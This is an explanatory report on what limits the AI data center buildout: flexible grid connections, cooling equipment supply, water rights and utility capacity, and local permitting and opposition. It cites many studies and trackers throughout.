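Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, which leaves much of the grid idle the rest of the time. Works in Progress reports that 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center could use this spare capacity if it agreed to reduce its consumption during the busiest hours, an arrangement called a flexible connection.

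Epoch AI's estimate of 76 GW from demand response comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They calculated how much constant new load each of 22 regional grids, which together serve about 95% of US peak demand, could carry if that load shrank whenever total demand would otherwise exceed past seasonal peaks.

| Share of the new load's annual energy cut | New load the grids could carry |
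|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

A cut of 0.25% is equivalent to switching a site off completely for 22 hours a year, although most of the cuts in the study are partial. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the cut would cost it $25,000–30,000 a year per megawatt, while opening one month late would cost it $800,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Batteries or backup generators could avoid the loss from the cuts.

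The 76 GW is best read as an upper estimate of what existing power plants could support. The study assumes electricity can flow freely within each region, but the line serving a data center campus may already be full. It also assumes that a grid that met a past peak could meet the same demand at other times, even though some plants may then be closed for maintenance. Ordinary growth in demand will also use part of the spare capacity before data centers can.

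Rules also need to reward flexible connections. Although flexible service is faster to get, 87% of power plant connection requests by capacity are for firm service, which guarantees that the grid can take a plant's output. In most regions, plants with flexible service aren't paid for being available at peak times. For large loads, the American Public Power Association reports that the Texas group study has a separate pathway for customers that accept cuts to their power supply.

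Federal policy has moved in the same direction. In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider national rules for loads above 20 MW that connect to transmission lines. The proposal would speed up connection studies for data centers that accept power cuts, and would make data centers pay for all the grid upgrades they need. ERCOT is largely outside the commission's authority, so Texas sets most of its own rules.

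### Queues in other countries

Ireland has a small grid, and data centers consumed about 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. The grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, but in December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centers connect if they provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand.

In the Netherlands, the shortage of grid capacity affects businesses of every kind, and nearly 12,000 were waiting for a connection in mid-2025. Data centers compete with factories and housing for the same lines, and new lines take years to build. Because the Dutch grid is small, the shortage probably shifts chips to other countries more than it reduces the world total.

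China could change the world total, but grid connections seem to be a weaker limit there. China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and the government steers new data centers toward western provinces with plentiful power. A shortage of advanced chips is more likely to hold back compute growth there.

### What a compute forecast inherits from utilities

A forecast based on utility projections can include both inflated demand and real grid limits, and how much of each depends on which projection it uses. ERCOT's preliminary forecast mostly reflects customer requests, so it is far too high and contains little information about what the grid can deliver. A forecaster who uses it should reduce it heavily to account for phantom projects, then check whether the grid could serve the rest.

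The growth rates that Epoch AI took from Virginia utilities in 2024 were much closer to what those utilities expected to serve, so the rates probably already reflect some of the wait for a grid connection.

The best guide to 2027 is the list of projects that have nearly finished the connection process. ERCOT had 8.8 GW of large loads that might connect in the first half of that year. If they draw 55% of their requested power, as earlier sites did, they will use about 4.9 GW. This figure already excludes phantom projects, so removing them from the queue wouldn't lower it, but another pause like the one in August would.

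The yearly allocations for 2028 to 2032 that ERCOT plans to publish in April 2027 should be far more useful than its queue, because they will show how much power the grid can deliver to projects that have passed the eligibility checks. Some developers won't use all the power they receive, so the allocations will be closer to an upper limit on power use than a forecast of it.

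## Whether cooling equipment is a limit

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so a campus that has secured 500 MW of power also needs equipment to carry away about 500 MW of heat. That equipment has its own manufacturers, waiting times and shortages.

### How heat leaves the building

In a liquid-cooled data center, heat passes through four stages:

1. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid, sits on the chip and absorbs its heat.
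2. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps the liquid around the racks and passes its heat to a separate loop of water.
3. This second loop, the facility water loop, carries the heat out of the hall.
4. Outdoor equipment releases the heat into the air.

The simplest outdoor machine is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator. Fans blow air over coils of warm liquid, so the liquid can't get colder than the air. An evaporative cooling tower can make the liquid colder than the air because some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. A chiller is a large refrigerator that can cool water far below the outdoor temperature, but its compressor uses a lot of electricity, and it still has to release heat through a dry cooler or a tower.

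Ordinary data centers cool their servers with air. This stops being practical at 100 kW per rack, as a short calculation shows:

flow needed = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026), a modelling study of 57 cities, uses a heat capacity of 3.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree for water mixed with antifreeze. If the liquid warms by 10°C, a 100 kW rack needs 100 ÷ (3.5 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kilograms, or about 3 liters, per second. Air holds much less heat per liter, so the same rack would need over 8,000 liters of it per second. Cooling gets harder as servers use more power in the same space. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027.

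### Waiting times

Cooling equipment arrives much sooner than transformers or turbines. *Supply chain*, an analysis by the construction consultancy Linesight, puts most US lead times for cooling equipment at 26–40 weeks in early 2026. Air handlers for computer rooms took about 24 weeks and prefabricated cooling modules about 38. By comparison, large backup generators took 100–105 weeks.

Prices also suggest that the shortage is mild. Linesight expected chillers and cooling towers to cost 10–12% more in late 2026 than in early 2024, and concluded that these systems were "not yet subject to severe supply bottlenecks". By comparison, gas turbine prices have roughly tripled since 2019.

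Developers who can't get chillers in time have some alternatives. *Factory Lead Times · Commercial & Applied* (2026), a price-desk list from the US company CFM Distributors, shows some standard air-cooled chillers as available within days. Trane (2026), a large chiller manufacturer, rents out units of up to 2 MW. A few dozen rented chillers could keep one building on schedule, but not a gigawatt campus.

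### What the manufacturers report

Manufacturers describe a tighter market than Linesight does. They have a reason to, since talk of shortages encourages customers to order early and accept higher prices.

Vertiv (2026), which makes cooling and power equipment for data centers, reported that its third-quarter sales rose 61% from a year earlier and its orders more than doubled. Those figures do not separate cooling from power equipment. According to 张 in *AI液冷龙头Vertiv Q3营收同比增长61%，订单增速超100%，盘前暴涨超15%*, Vertiv did not publish an updated backlog, so outsiders can't calculate how long a new customer would wait.

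Vertiv can expand fairly quickly. According to Statementdog's *Vertiv Holdings Co (VRT) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, an account of Vertiv's October 2025 earnings call, the company adds capacity mainly at existing plants, usually 6–12 months ahead of demand. By comparison, a new transformer factory takes two to three years.

Modine, a smaller company that makes Airedale chillers, gives more detail about cooling alone. Its data center sales rose 95% in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to Byerly's *What Modine Manufacturing (MOD) Said on Its Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). It had 13 chiller production lines running and planned to increase that by about half, to 20, by the end of its fiscal year in March 2027. Modine's *Production of Airedale® Chillers for Data Center Customers Begins* (2026) announced the opening of another plant, in Texas, in November.

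Modine's chief executive, Neil Brinker, said demand exceeded the company's capacity. Yet its chiller plants made every delivery on time in September and October. Both can be true if Modine accepts only the orders it can fill and turns other customers away or asks them to wait.

Parts seem to be a bigger problem than assembly. Patel and Ahn, reporters at Hunterbrook Media, examined what appears to be Modine's internal planning database, which someone had posted publicly. It lists a fan shortage that was holding up about $114 million of orders in July 2026 and an evaporator shortage that affected another $25.6 million. The evaporator is the part of a chiller where the refrigerant absorbs heat. Modine had also paused at least $149 million of projects because it had too few engineers.

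Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund owned Modine shares when the article came out, and Modine did not confirm that the data were genuine. But Modine's accounts support what the article says about components. Byerly reports that higher material costs took about 3.75 percentage points off the profit margin of Modine's data center business, partly because Modine paid suppliers more to secure parts, which it would have had no reason to do if it were merely talking up a shortage.

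Modine responded by finding other suppliers. It accepted fans from Delta Electronics, and shipping records show 75 tons of blowers from Delta arriving in July and August. It also planned to approve a second supplier of coils for a $204 million order of air handlers. By November, it had supply agreements for fans and evaporators but was still negotiating with a compressor manufacturer. A manager at one coil supplier told Patel and Ahn that building new factories would take 18 months to three years, so a shortage of parts could outlast the expansion of chiller plants.

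CDUs are also attracting new suppliers. Modine's files describe prototypes of a 1 MW unit that the company hopes to qualify for Nvidia's servers. But Knuhtsen and colleagues warned in June that one type of cooling equipment would probably become "the next big bottleneck". They named it only to paying clients, so the warning is hard to check.

AI companies can easily afford higher chiller prices. In May 2026, Modine announced an agreement to reserve more than $4 billion of chiller capacity for one customer from 2027 to 2029, with $165 million paid up front. Patel and Ahn identify the customer as Google and the product as 3,512 chillers of 3 MW each, at $1.2 million apiece. That is $400 per kilowatt of cooling, or about 1% of the $38,000 per kilowatt that a data center and its servers cost. The chillers could remove about 10.5 GW of heat, although some would be spares and Google doesn't have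 to buy them all.

### Late chillers at Nebius and elsewhere

The Nebius data center in New Jersey is the best-documented example of a site waiting for cooling. Its developer, DataOne, had promised 25 MW by July 2025, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the site by satellite. In September, they saw crews lifting the first chillers onto the roof, enough to cool 25 MW, and that capacity opened around October. Crews were still installing the rest of the building's chillers on December 15, so the campus had about a quarter of the capacity promised for the end of the year.

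The missing chillers explain at most 25 MW of the 75 MW shortfall, because the first building was designed for only 50 MW. They are also weak evidence of a chiller shortage. A DataOne executive blamed late deliveries for two months of the delay, but slow installation also held up the building, and Knuhtsen and colleagues do not name the suppliers.

Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, is similar. Satellite images from October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers, but the company attributed its delays to permits, design changes, weather and construction. Chillers are among the last large items to be installed, and they sit outdoors, where they are visible in satellite images. A roof without chillers is therefore good evidence that a building will open late, whatever the cause.

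Evidence of trouble with the chillers themselves is somewhat better at OpenAI's campus in Abilene. Modine's files record late deliveries, repairs to units and pressure on the testing schedule at two buildings there, but crews had already installed 28 chillers at one of the buildings.

### Chips that accept warmer water

Some new data centers may need far fewer chillers. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that servers with the company's new Rubin chips could be cooled with water at 45°C. ACHR News quoted him as saying that "no water chillers are necessary for data centers" at that temperature. The next day, shares of two chiller manufacturers fell, Modine's by 7.5% and Johnson Controls' by 6.2%, according to Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026).

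Warmer water helps because a dry cooler needs the outdoor air to be cooler than the liquid. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* explains that coolant enters the server at 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. The dry cooler only has to bring it back to 45°C, which it can do on most summer days. The technical blogger manishklach, a weaker source, estimates that a site supplying water at 45°C could run without chillers until the air reached about 40°C, but that one supplying it at 35°C would need them above about 28°C.

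A limit of 40°C would cover most of Europe and much of North America all year, but not the deserts of the American Southwest. Las Vegas reached about 44°C in the summer of 2025, according to Network World's *Raising the temp on liquid cooling* (2026). At that temperature, a dry cooler has almost no temperature difference to work with. Das modelled a 10 MW data center in 12 US locations and found that dry cooling was not enough during the hottest hours in Phoenix, Las Vegas or Tucson.

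Humidity matters less, because a dry cooler doesn't rely on evaporation. In *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), a simulated site in hot, humid Tampa used less energy with a warm-water system than with a chilled-water one in 91% of hours. The other 9% came in cool, dry weather when the servers were mostly idle, and the difference was small.

Data centers will still need chillers, though, as the Uptime Institute argued in its reply to Huang, *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026). One reason is that many liquid-cooled AI servers still use air to cool some of their parts. Air removes about 20% or more of the heat, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), and it has to be cooler than the liquid. Nvidia says that Rubin servers are cooled entirely by liquid, but a campus may also house older servers and other companies' chips.

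Another reason is that cooling equipment has to handle the hottest day. Nvidia's cooling director says data centers in some climates might need chillers for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. Such a site would save nearly all the electricity that chillers use, but it would still have to buy the chillers. They could be smaller, since dry coolers would remove part of the heat, or the operator could slow the servers down during those hours.

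Orders show no sign of a collapse in demand so far. Ten months after Huang's speech, Modine reported its fourth record quarter in a row for data center orders.

### Water or electricity

If a site needs chillers, its developer can save electricity by evaporating water for cooling. Evaporation cools most effectively in hot, dry weather, when dry coolers and chillers perform poorly.

At a hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT equipment running at full load, cooling with chillers and dry coolers takes 10 MW on average and 20 MW on the hottest afternoons. Das estimates that adding evaporation saves a median of 30% of cooling electricity. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a saving of 25–35% at the summer peak. Nvidia says conventional cooling towers use 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt a year.

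| 100 MW of IT equipment | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Water per year | 260 million gallons | Close to zero |
| Cooling electricity per year | 61 GWh | 88 GWh |
| Cooling power on the hottest days | 13–15 MW | 20 MW |

The evaporative site uses about 10 gallons of water for each kilowatt-hour it saves, near the low end of the 8–56 gallons that Das calculated. These figures are rough because the savings come from studies of different cooling systems and climates. They also cover only water used on site. Dry cooling needs more electricity, so it moves some of the water use to power plants.

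The extra electricity for dry cooling costs little. At the 8.34 cents per kWh that Epoch AI assumes, the extra 26 GWh would cost $2.2 million a year, about 0.25% of the site's total annual cost. The extra 5–7 MW of peak demand can matter more. If the grid connection were fixed at 120 MW, evaporative cooling would leave room for about 104–106 MW of IT equipment instead of 100 MW, so a developer short of power but not water could run 4–6% more chips.

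Hybrid systems use water only when it helps most. In a two-year trial described in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, one such system cut a data center's water use from 1.27 to 0.70 liters per kWh without using more energy. However, a site that uses little water over the year may still need a lot on hot days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes a new data center that will circulate the same water past its servers in a closed loop but still need up to 8 million gallons a day for its outdoor equipment in the hottest weather. The city's capacity to supply that much water and the developer's legal right to it are separate limits.

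The trade-off between water and electricity use is weaker with 45°C cooling water. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) predicts that dry cooling could then use little electricity and little or no water in many locations.

### A short delay or a cap

Cooling equipment has lead times of 26–40 weeks, well within a two-year construction period, so it will rarely delay completion unless a supplier delivers late.

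Output could be a tighter limit in 2027. Suppose cooling manufacturers could supply exactly the 13.6 GW that Goldman Sachs expects US developers to add in 2026, and increased their output by 60% a year, about as fast as Vertiv's sales are growing:

| Year | Data centers that manufacturers could cool |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 13.6 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW |
| 2028 | 35 GW |
| 2029 | 56 GW |
| 2030 | 89 GW |

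In this example, cooling falls well short of the 36 GW that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027 but almost reaches it in 2028. The shortage would probably be smaller in practice. Many suppliers told Linesight they still had some spare capacity, and developers in mild climates can replace chillers with dry coolers. If manufacturers sustain 60% annual growth for four years, by 2030 they could cool at least twice the 28–44 GW implied by Wood Mackenzie's forecast for electrical equipment. Growth of 35% a year would still be enough for 45 GW.

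Cooling is therefore more likely to cause short delays than to cap the buildout. A forecast that leaves out cooling could be somewhat too high for 2027 if it projects growth as fast as Goldman's does, but leaving it out makes little difference to slower forecasts or to totals for 2030. The IEA's outlook does not list cooling equipment among the bottlenecks.

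## Whether water rights and water systems limit data centers

Evaporative cooling saves electricity on hot days, but it also needs the most water then. A developer can face three separate limits on getting that water. The river or aquifer may hold too little, the law may not let anyone take more from it, or the local treatment plant and pipes may be too small to meet demand on the hottest day of the year.

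Suppose a city draws on a river that carries 500 million gallons a day (MGD). The city has a right to take 20 MGD, its treatment plant can produce 15 MGD, and its customers use 14 MGD on the hottest day. If a data center asks for 3 MGD, the city has to refuse, even though the river has plenty of water and the city could legally take more. Buying water rights wouldn't help the developer, but paying for a larger treatment plant would.

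### How much water data centers use

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, while consumptive use is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. A typical data center consumes 74% of what it withdraws, according to the Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group. Withdrawals at individual sites range from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) estimates that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters (17.4 billion gallons) of water on site in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. The power plants that supplied them consumed about 12 times as much. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) revised the laboratory's electricity estimates but gave no new figure for water.

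Crop irrigation takes about 105,000 million gallons of water a day (MGD), based on federal figures cited in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study by Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and three colleagues. That is over 1,300 times the 68–79 MGD that data centers withdrew in 2024.

Another popular comparison, with golf courses, is misleading because a larger share of data centers' water is drinkable. Drinking water makes up about 10% or less of what golf courses use, according to Ren and colleagues. Data centers get an estimated 97% of their water from public water systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), and most of it is drinkable.

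The Congressional Research Service also puts data centers' direct use at about 2% of US water consumption, which looks too high. The laboratory's figure works out at about 48 million gallons a day, only 1.1% of the water that public systems consume, and those systems account for only part of the national total. Estimates vary partly because researchers choose to count different things. In a US example in *Estimating data center water use*, such choices changed the result about 24-fold.

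Even an accurate national total would be a poor guide to conditions in a single town, because water is hard to move over long distances. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, consumed about 550 million gallons in 2025, according to *Thirst for Data*, a report by Anderson and Stellato from the University of Colorado's law school. That is about 3% of the laboratory's national figure for 2023, but nearly 40% of the city's annual consumption.

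### Who has the right to take water

Western states generally follow prior appropriation, or "first in time, first in right". Each water right has a priority date, and in a shortage the holders of the oldest rights get their water first. Suppose a farm has a 1900 right to 60 million gallons per day (MGD), a city has a 1950 right to 30 MGD, and a data center has a 2026 right to 10 MGD. If a drought leaves only 80 MGD in the river, the farm gets its full 60, the city gets 20, and the data center gets nothing.

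A new water right is therefore a poor basis for a campus that has to run all year. In Texas, existing users hold the rights to most surface water, so the law firm Gray Reed expects developers to buy or lease rights from them. It advises developers to check a right's priority date before signing.

A 500 MW campus with 357 MW of IT equipment would need about 930 million gallons of water a year for conventional cooling towers. That is about 2,850 acre-feet, the unit used in water law; one acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot. If a farm consumed three acre-feet per acre each year, the developer would have to buy the irrigation rights for about 950 acres. Reason's opinion article *The Data Center Water Panic Has a Better Answer* (2026) argues that such sales could settle most disputes over data center water, but acknowledges that water markets face significant obstacles in many places.

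Eastern states mostly follow riparian law, which the Utah Legislature summarizes as a landowner's right to use a reasonable amount of water as it crosses the property. A developer can acquire the right by buying land on a river, but may also need a state or local permit to withdraw the water. The right has no priority date to protect it from later users, and what counts as reasonable can depend on the neighbors' needs.

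Groundwater has its own rules. According to the legal news site Mondaq, Texas landowners can generally pump the water under their land, but local groundwater districts set limits and require permits. In 2023, Arizona stopped approving new subdivisions around Phoenix that rely on groundwater. The anonymous Compute Law Blog, a weak source, reports that a data center outside a city's service area may still be able to pump groundwater under an industrial permit. If so, a data center could get water where a new housing development could not.

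Most developers avoid these questions by signing a supply contract with a city or other water utility, which is then responsible for having the necessary water rights. The Congressional Research Service notes that this may take fewer steps and less time than developing a private supply. In many states, a utility must serve customers in its area if it has enough capacity and water rights.

Utilities can still set conditions. Aurora Water, near Denver, refuses to supply the largest and least efficient users, although Anderson and Stellato note that its guide leaves room for negotiation. A data center that contracts with a utility is also exposed to any shortage the utility faces. Phoenix, Tucson, Scottsdale and Mesa all host data centers and get a significant share of their water from the Colorado River.

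### Supplying the hottest day

Water utilities size their plants and pipes for the day of highest demand. They compare customers by peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average daily use. The peaking factor is usually 1.5–2.5 for customers other than data centers.

Data centers that evaporate water only in hot weather have much higher peaking factors. At one site in Iowa, Ren and colleagues found that water use in the peak month was 4.3 times the monthly average. They multiplied this by 1.5, a standard minimum allowance for variation within a month, to estimate a daily peaking factor of about 6.5.

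An AI data center in Wisconsin requested 0.7 million gallons of water per day but expected to use only about 23,000 gallons on an average day, so its peak demand was about 30 times its average. The utility would have to reserve the full capacity and would sell about 3% of it over the year. Cooling that saves water over the year can therefore still require a large treatment plant, with little revenue from water sales to pay for it.

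To estimate national needs, Ren and colleagues took water use from the 2024 reports of 12 large data center companies. They assumed that computing loads would grow 21–32% a year and that water use per unit of computing energy would stay the same. They then multiplied average daily withdrawals by a peaking factor of 4.5:

| US data centers, in MGD | Low growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily withdrawal, 2024 | 68 | 79 |
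| Average daily withdrawal, 2030 | 223 | 402 |
| Peak capacity needed, 2024 | 306 | 357 |
| Peak capacity needed, 2030 | 1,003 | 1,809 |
| New capacity needed | 697 | 1,451 |

New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons per day (MGD) on average. If data centers cut their water use per unit of computing energy by 10% a year, they would need only 227–604 MGD of new capacity.

The peaking factor of 4.5 reflects the capacity that data centers reserve, which is often more than they use. Based on actual use, the factor across Northern Virginia is an estimated 3.5–3.7. A factor of 3.6 would reduce the new capacity needed by a fifth, to about 560–1,160 MGD. However, Goldman Sachs expects US data center power demand to more than double between 2025 and 2027, faster than in the study's high-growth case.

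Ren and colleagues value water capacity at $10–40 million for each million gallons per day (MGD), based on 17 projects, so the new capacity would cost $7–58 billion. A data center with 100 MW of IT equipment generally needs 0.5–2.5 MGD at its peak if it uses evaporative cooling, and possibly more than 5 MGD in a hot climate. Outside hot climates, the water capacity for such a data center would cost $5–100 million, at most about 2.6% of the $3.8 billion cost of the data center and its servers.

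Spare capacity and faster expansion are harder to buy. By the same ratio, the 500 MW campus would need about 1.8–8.9 million gallons per day (MGD). In a 2006 federal survey, spare treatment capacity averaged 0.84 MGD in systems serving 10,001–50,000 people and 3.86 MGD in those serving 100,001–500,000. Ren and colleagues doubt that spare capacity has changed much since then, because utilities usually expand in line with population. Large expansions take several years, and finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

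A data center can reduce its peak water demand by filling tanks before hot weather. In a model of a 105 MW site, *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that a larger tank substantially reduces the peak, although the model assumes perfect forecasts. If a campus needed 5 million gallons a day during a heat wave and the city could supply only 3 million, it would need 20 million gallons of storage to last ten days, or about 30 Olympic swimming pools. A month would require 60 million gallons, so tanks are much better suited to short heat waves.

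### What state water plans include

The Texas Water Development Board's *2027 State Water Plan* (2026), adopted in July, does not adjust its long-term projections for the growth of data centers. The board had too little historical data to do so and intends to collect more for future plans, according to WaterWorld's *Texas releases 2027 State Water Plan outlining long-term water supply strategy*. Even without data center growth, the draft plan called for $174 billion of spending over 50 years, as E&E News' *Texas water plan ignores data center surge* reports.

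Estimates of what the plan leaves out may count more than the water data centers use on site. The environmental group Sierra Club's *It's Official* (2026) cites a research center's estimates that Texas data centers use 25 billion gallons a year now and could use up to 161 billion within five years, or 2.7% of the state's water use. The first figure is higher than Berkeley Lab's estimate of on-site use for the whole country in 2023, so it almost certainly includes water used by power plants. A University of Texas paper gives the same figure for 2025 and does include power plants' water, according to Strategic Partnerships' *AI data center boom widens Texas water funding shortfall*. The 161 billion probably includes it too, which makes it a poor guide to how much water cities will have to supply.

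State reporting requirements may provide better data. Texas utility regulators must report on data centers' energy and water use by the end of 2026. A 2026 Utah law requires annual reports from large data centers that use at least 75 acre-feet (about 24 million gallons) of water a year.

The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin included data centers in its 2025 study of the Washington, DC, area's water supply to 2050. This was warranted because data center water use in Northern Virginia rose by about 86% between 2019 and 2023, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*.

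### Projects that ran into water limits

The clearest case of a utility without enough water is in Newton County, Georgia. In 2025, a data center developer requested about 6 million gallons a day, which the county's existing system couldn't supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority told The New York Times. The county expected water rates to rise 33% over two years to pay for expansion unless it found outside funding.

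In Lebanon, Indiana, the limit is the time needed to build new water supply. The closed-loop data center that Meta is building there, described in the previous section, has an allocation of 8 MGD, but the full amount will not be available until 2031. The water has to come from a project that will take about six years, cost more than $1 billion and add 25 MGD of supply for a whole development district. Ren and colleagues warn that the data center may not be able to run at full capacity before 2031, though Meta could presumably run most of its servers on all but the hottest days, or install more dry cooling.

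Google's planned campus in Botetourt County, Virginia, may need more water than local sources can supply. The local water authority can provide 2 million gallons a day at first, and the agreement allows for up to 8 million. According to a county record, supplying the larger amount would limit the water available to other communities and require new sources. The necessary infrastructure could cost about $300 million, which the authority expects Google to pay. The first phase can go ahead, but the expansion could be delayed for many years.

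Utilities can also force data centers to change their design. In 2022, West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa announced that it would consider new data centers only if they used technology that significantly reduced their peak water demand. Many data centers in Northern Virginia use dry cooling, which Ren and colleagues attribute partly to the limited capacity of the local utility, Loudoun Water. Statistics record these data centers as using little water, although some might have used more if it had been available.

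Thames Water, Britain's largest water utility, has reportedly discussed restricting data centers' water use on the hottest days or objecting to new projects. London's data centers therefore face a peak-day problem similar to the one in Georgia, even though London's climate is much milder.

Developers have solved the problem elsewhere by paying for infrastructure. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to spend $25 million on water and wastewater improvements to get about 0.64 million gallons of water per day. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft paid for a plant that treats wastewater so it can be reused for purposes such as cooling.

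Recycling a data center's own wastewater helps only a little, because about three-quarters of the water the center withdraws evaporates. A site that withdrew 4 million gallons a day would have only 1 million left to recycle and would still need 3 million from elsewhere. Treated sewage from the surrounding city can supply much more if there are separate pipes to carry it and other customers don't already want it. The Congressional Research Service reports that many operators are interested in reuse but don't know which permits they need. Only 20 states had rules or guidelines for industrial reuse in early 2024.

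### Real shortages and political arguments

Opponents often cite water use even where a data center would have little effect on the supply. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls water "a convenient hook on which to hang more general opposition to data centers". ITIF generally favors new technology, but its claim is plausible. A campus with dry cooling may use little more water than an office building, and residents may object mainly to its noise, power use or appearance.

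Utility records help distinguish the two. In Botetourt County, the warning about future shortages is in an agreement between the county and its water authority that includes specific quantities. An objection that cites only the national total or another data center's annual use is much weaker evidence of a local shortage.

A legislature can also make it harder for data centers to get water rights, even where there is enough water. Under a 2026 Idaho law, HB 895, data centers' water needs conflict with "the local public interest", and the state's water director must consider this when a data center applies for a new water right or the transfer of an existing one. But Anderson and Stellato expect the law to have a limited effect, because many data centers use water that a city already has the rights to.

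Water scarcity doesn't seem to deter developers. About two-thirds of the US data centers built or under development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, compared with 38% of all existing ones, according to a law firm's article, Gravel2Gavel's *Structuring Water Resilience for Data Center Development*. The long delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe in detail, at Nebius, Core Scientific and Project Jupiter, all had causes other than water scarcity.

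### Location and cooling design

Water affects where developers build and how they cool their sites much more than it affects total compute. A developer who can't get enough water can usually move, pay for new capacity or use dry cooling.

The extra power that dry cooling uses gives a rough upper estimate of how much water limits could reduce compute. In the previous section's example, a site with 100 MW of IT equipment and a fixed grid connection could run 4–6% more chips if it used evaporative cooling. If every new US data center had to give up evaporation and none could get more power to compensate, the country would lose about 5% of its new computing capacity. With compute growing 1.7- to 2.2-fold a year, that is three to five weeks of growth. The real loss would be smaller, because many new sites will use dry cooling anyway.

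Ren and colleagues are more worried, citing a December 2025 projection by the consultancy E3 that within five years water will matter more than power in choosing sites. That could be true in places such as central Arizona, where dry cooling works worst and cities depend on a shrinking river. But even if E3 is right, the national total of compute need not fall, because developers can build the same amount at sites chosen for their water.

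A national compute forecast can therefore leave out water with little loss of accuracy, but a forecast for a single state or campus needs to include it, especially if the site depends on evaporative cooling and the utility has not yet built the capacity to supply the water.

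## Whether land-use permits and local opposition limit data centers

A developer with enough power, cooling and water still needs permission to build. Elected officials make many of these decisions and can refuse a data center because voters dislike it.

### Who can refuse a site

Zoning rules determine what owners may build on a piece of land. If the rules already allow data centers, the developer mainly needs approval of a site plan, which shows the buildings, roads and drainage. If they don't, the developer must apply for rezoning, and a city council or county board usually votes on the request after public hearings. City councils in Arizona have unanimously rejected major AI data centers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026).

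A project may also need a federal environmental review if it uses federal land or money, or depends on a federal permit. Power lines, pipelines and roads need rights-of-way, which are permissions to cross other people's land.

| Approval | Who can refuse | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county board | 12–24 months in Maryland, about nine in Lee County, Florida |
| Site plan | Planning commission or staff | 6–9 months in Maryland |
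| Federal environmental review | The agency that owns the land, provides the money or issues the permit | Legal deadline of one year for a short assessment or two for a full one, with extensions possible |
| Right-of-way | Each landowner on the route, including state land offices | Varies, and one refusal can force a new route |

Rezoning is the easiest land-use approval for opponents to block, because the local board has wide discretion over it. Officials have much less freedom to reject a site plan that follows the rules, so a developer can avoid a rezoning vote by buying land that already has the right zoning.

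A local refusal isn't always final. Fortune (2026) reported that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began within weeks of a vote against it. The developer had sued the township, which settled.

### Counting the projects that opposition stopped

Three trackers count data center projects that ran into local opposition, and each uses a different definition. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, an initiative of the company 10a Labs, combines blocked and delayed projects in one figure. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only projects canceled after sustained opposition. Its data come from Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service that follows public officials, regulatory filings and local media. The climate company Relae also counts projects that opposition stopped, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*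 (Johnson, 2026).

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch (blocked or delayed) | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch (blocked or delayed) | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro (canceled) | January–September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion |
| Relae (stopped) | Third quarter of 2026 | 16, up from 7 a year earlier | Not given |

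The second-quarter figures, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), are much lower than the first-quarter figures, while half of Heatmap's $260 billion came in the third quarter. These trends don't necessarily conflict, because a project delayed in the winter can be canceled in the summer.

Trackers also differ in which projects they cover. Heatmap Pro counted 25 canceled data center projects in the United States in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate had only nine canceled projects in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

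The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW. For 2026, the dollar figures give a rough idea of the capacity. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for about 9 GW. If developers announced only the cost of the site and buildings, which is about $10 billion per gigawatt, the same sum would pay for 26 GW. The cancellations are large compared with the 13.6 GW that Goldman Sachs expects US developers to open in 2026, but small compared with the more than 1,000 GW of requests in US large-load queues.

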